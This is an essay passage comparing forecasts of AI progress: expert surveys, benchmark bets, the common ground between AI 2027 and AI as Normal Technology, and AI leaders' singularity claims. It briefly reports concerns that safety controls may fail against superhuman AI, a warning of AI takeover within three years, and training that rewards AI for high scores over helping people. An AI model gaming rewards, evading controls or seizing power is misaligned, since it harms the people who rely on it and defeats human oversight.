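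In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about the economic effects of AI mainly because they expect different kinds of AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variance, a measure of spread, in the economists' forecasts for 2030, and concluded that he was wrong. About 79% of the variance came from each forecaster's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were.

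This is good evidence, but the gap is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios for the calculation, so an economist who expects an assistant that can write literature reviews may be grouped with one who expects laboratories that run themselves. The calculation then counts the difference between their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The sample is also selective, since only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

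### Forecasts and bets with results

Short-term forecasts let people check whose expectations have been more accurate. So far, the panel's experts have tended to expect too little of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 question about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

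Similarly, in a survey in the spring of 2026, the median expert expected AI to be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's measure by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The experts did not expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks until 2030. If the length kept doubling every 3.5 months, as METR has found for its 50% measure since 2024, AI would get from 3.1 hours to eight in about five months.

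People who take an intelligence explosion more seriously have forecast benchmark scores more accurately. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a public survey from the year before, whose respondents were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their median forecast for when AI would be better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes the survey as a way to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*.

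These results favour forecasters who expect fast progress, but they provide little evidence about what happens when AI takes over research. A person can extend a benchmark trend correctly for a year and still be wrong about whether it will later steepen.

Bets have the same limitation. In 2022, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded their disagreement about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky, who expected a more sudden takeoff, gave it at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it less than 8%. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI earned gold-medal scores by solving five of the six problems.

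Yudkowsky had given the result at least twice the probability that the other man had, so an observer who had trusted the two equally should now give odds of about two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. The two had agreed in advance to count the result as one "bit" of credit, which means this doubling. This modest gain concerns the speed of progress in mathematics more than the shape of a takeoff. Both men had thought the result unlikely.

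Two better-known bets are still open. Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor on the Turing test runs until 2029. In the other, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in 2024 that by the end of 2027 AI would manage at least eight of ten hard tasks, including a Pulitzer-quality book and a Nobel-quality discovery. If Brundage wins, the slowdown position will look much less plausible, but neither a surge nor an intelligence explosion will look more likely than the other.

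### What the rival authors agreed on

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both appeared in April 2025 and seemed to stand for opposite views. That September, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground was hard to find because people committed to one worldview struggle to understand the other.

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought the authors together and wrote the first draft of a joint statement. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement.

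Most of these points depend on "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Until it exists, they all expect AI to behave like a normal technology. They expect that when AI automates one part of research, another part will slow down the rest, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. They all agree that the result would not be normal if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade.

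In 2025, the *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Both sides therefore thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025. They thought AI might beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029.

They still differed on several questions:

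- **Where strong AGI can come from.** Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build it inside a laboratory, while the *AI 2027* authors expect AI companies to get there by automating their own research.
- **What benchmarks show.** Both sides see a gap between test scores and useful work, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much larger. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.
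- **How long AI will stay unreliable.** The *AI 2027* authors think that developers will probably fix the flaws within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer.
- **What will keep AI safe.** Both sides want controls that work even if an AI system has bad goals. The *AI 2027* authors expect such controls to fail against superhuman AI, so they consider it essential to give it the right goals.

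They also agreed on many policies. Both sides want independent audits, whistleblower protections and governments with enough expertise to follow the technology, and neither would let current AI control critical systems. They all consider a secret intelligence explosion dangerous, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one is possible.

Some of this common ground has since disappeared. By November 2026 the *AI 2027* team thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, so they no longer expect an ordinary world in early 2029. Asterisk also records a shared expectation that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by then. That already looks too cautious, because AI systems have since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, although people still chose the questions and mathematics may not be the kind of science that was meant.

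Shorter statements sort people less well. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a statement organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in July 2026 (Görgen, 2026). Its four sentences leave little room for the questions that divide its signatories.

### What the leaders of AI companies call it

Sam Altman makes one of the smoother forecasts but describes it in the strongest terms. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he writes, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Vernor Vinge used "event horizon" to mean a boundary that nobody can see past, yet Altman predicts in the same essay that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

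Altman says that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although "it's one smooth curve". Kevin Kelly had used the same property of exponentials to argue that the singularity is an illusion, but Altman still uses the term.

But he does not describe a plain exponential throughout. He calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and imagines doing a decade's research in a year or even a month, a speed-up of 10 or 120 times. His forecast is therefore closest to a surge or a gradual intelligence explosion. His prediction that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026 has held up well in mathematics.

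Altman's claim in July 2026 that the world was now "in the singularity" drew several replies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported an expert's view that a recent breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, did not prove the singularity had arrived. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus argues that intelligence has many dimensions, that AI has advanced much further on some than on others, and that there will probably be no single magic moment. Altman does not expect a single moment either. He and Marcus disagree about how far AI has come and whether a gradual change should be called a singularity.

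Marcus prefers "foothills", the word used by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It implies that the singularity is still ahead, but leaves open how sharply technology will accelerate.

Elon Musk has announced the singularity more than once. LaPresse (2026) reports that in January he said "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to an event horizon, a point of no return. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, reports that in February he saw the beginning of the singularity in a website where AI programs post messages to one another, although by his January account it had already begun.

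Electrek (2026) compares these announcements with Musk's forecasts. In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, and when that year ended without it, he moved the date to 2026. The article suggests that he was trying to connect Tesla with enthusiasm for AI while its car sales fell. People who sell AI benefit when others think it is about to change everything, so what they call themselves is weak evidence that it will.

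Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the milder word "exponential" but makes a stronger claim than Altman. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he argues that if the exponential continues, which he says is "not certain", AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He also describes the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion, writing that AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself (quoted in Lockwood, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*).

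Amodei supports his forecast with a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities. Lockwood compares this with the way people reinterpreted Moore's law so that it would still hold. A supporter can always make a jagged trend look smooth by taking a broader view. The criticism is fair unless the supporter names a measure in advance.

In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also considers economic "hypergrowth" possible. He wants the US government to be able to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. He therefore expects very fast acceleration and wants to steer it.

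Christiano is the clearest example of someone whose level of concern can't be inferred from a label. He is known for expecting a gradual takeoff, yet in November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. These views are compatible because a gradual takeoff can start soon. One that began in 2026 and took three years would be over by 2029. Christiano worries that training rewards AI for getting high scores instead of for helping people, and a gradual takeoff does not remove that problem.

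### Facts, outlook or words

Fisher and Severini argue that the main disagreements about AI's future are philosophical, not technical. They divide people into transformationalists, who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and skeptics, who do not. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, and weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, also make long-term forecasts but reach different conclusions. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead. Fisher and Severini give the example of Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

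This scheme sorts people by how confident they are, not by how large a break they expect. Fisher and Severini count Altman as a strong transformationalist because in 2021 he called the coming change "unstoppable". Amodei expects a sharper change but admits that the trend might stop, which makes him a weak transformationalist. Similarly, one person could be certain of a surge while another gives a sudden singularity a 10% chance.

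They think people divide over three questions that science cannot settle. The first is whether a machine can be genuinely intelligent. The answer matters less than they suggest, because a program that finds proofs or better training methods speeds up research whether or not it understands them.

The second is how far back and ahead a forecaster may reasonably look. Here the difference is one of outlook. Kurzweil draws one curve from the beginning of the universe to the 2040s, while most economists distrust any trend that extends beyond their data. Temperament may also play a part. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, has partly attributed his fears to being "mildly depressed".

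Their third question is whether innovations will come faster than bottlenecks. They describe three possible worlds: stagnation if bottlenecks grow faster, a steady state if the two keep pace, and a singularity if innovations come faster. This is close to the comparison between λ and β in the model of research, so it's a factual question, though nobody has good enough data to answer it yet. As long as estimates range from slow growth to an explosion, people answer it according to their outlook.

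Fisher and Severini also cite evidence that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and say that transformationalists should expect it to double instead. The second claim is mistaken, because progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find.

Different disputes therefore have different causes. Altman and Marcus argue partly about a word. The joint statement records agreement about what strong AGI would do and disagreement about whether a laboratory can build it. That is a factual disagreement about AI, the kind Cunningham described. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagree mostly about what follows once capable AI exists.

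Belief that AGI is coming can also make it arrive sooner. Vinge argued in 1993 that superhuman AI would be so advantageous that people would compete to build it first. Fisher and Severini add that this race depends on the competitors' belief that somebody will succeed. If enough powerful companies and governments think AGI is inevitable, they will spend what it takes to build it, and may do so sooner than a neutral forecaster would have expected.
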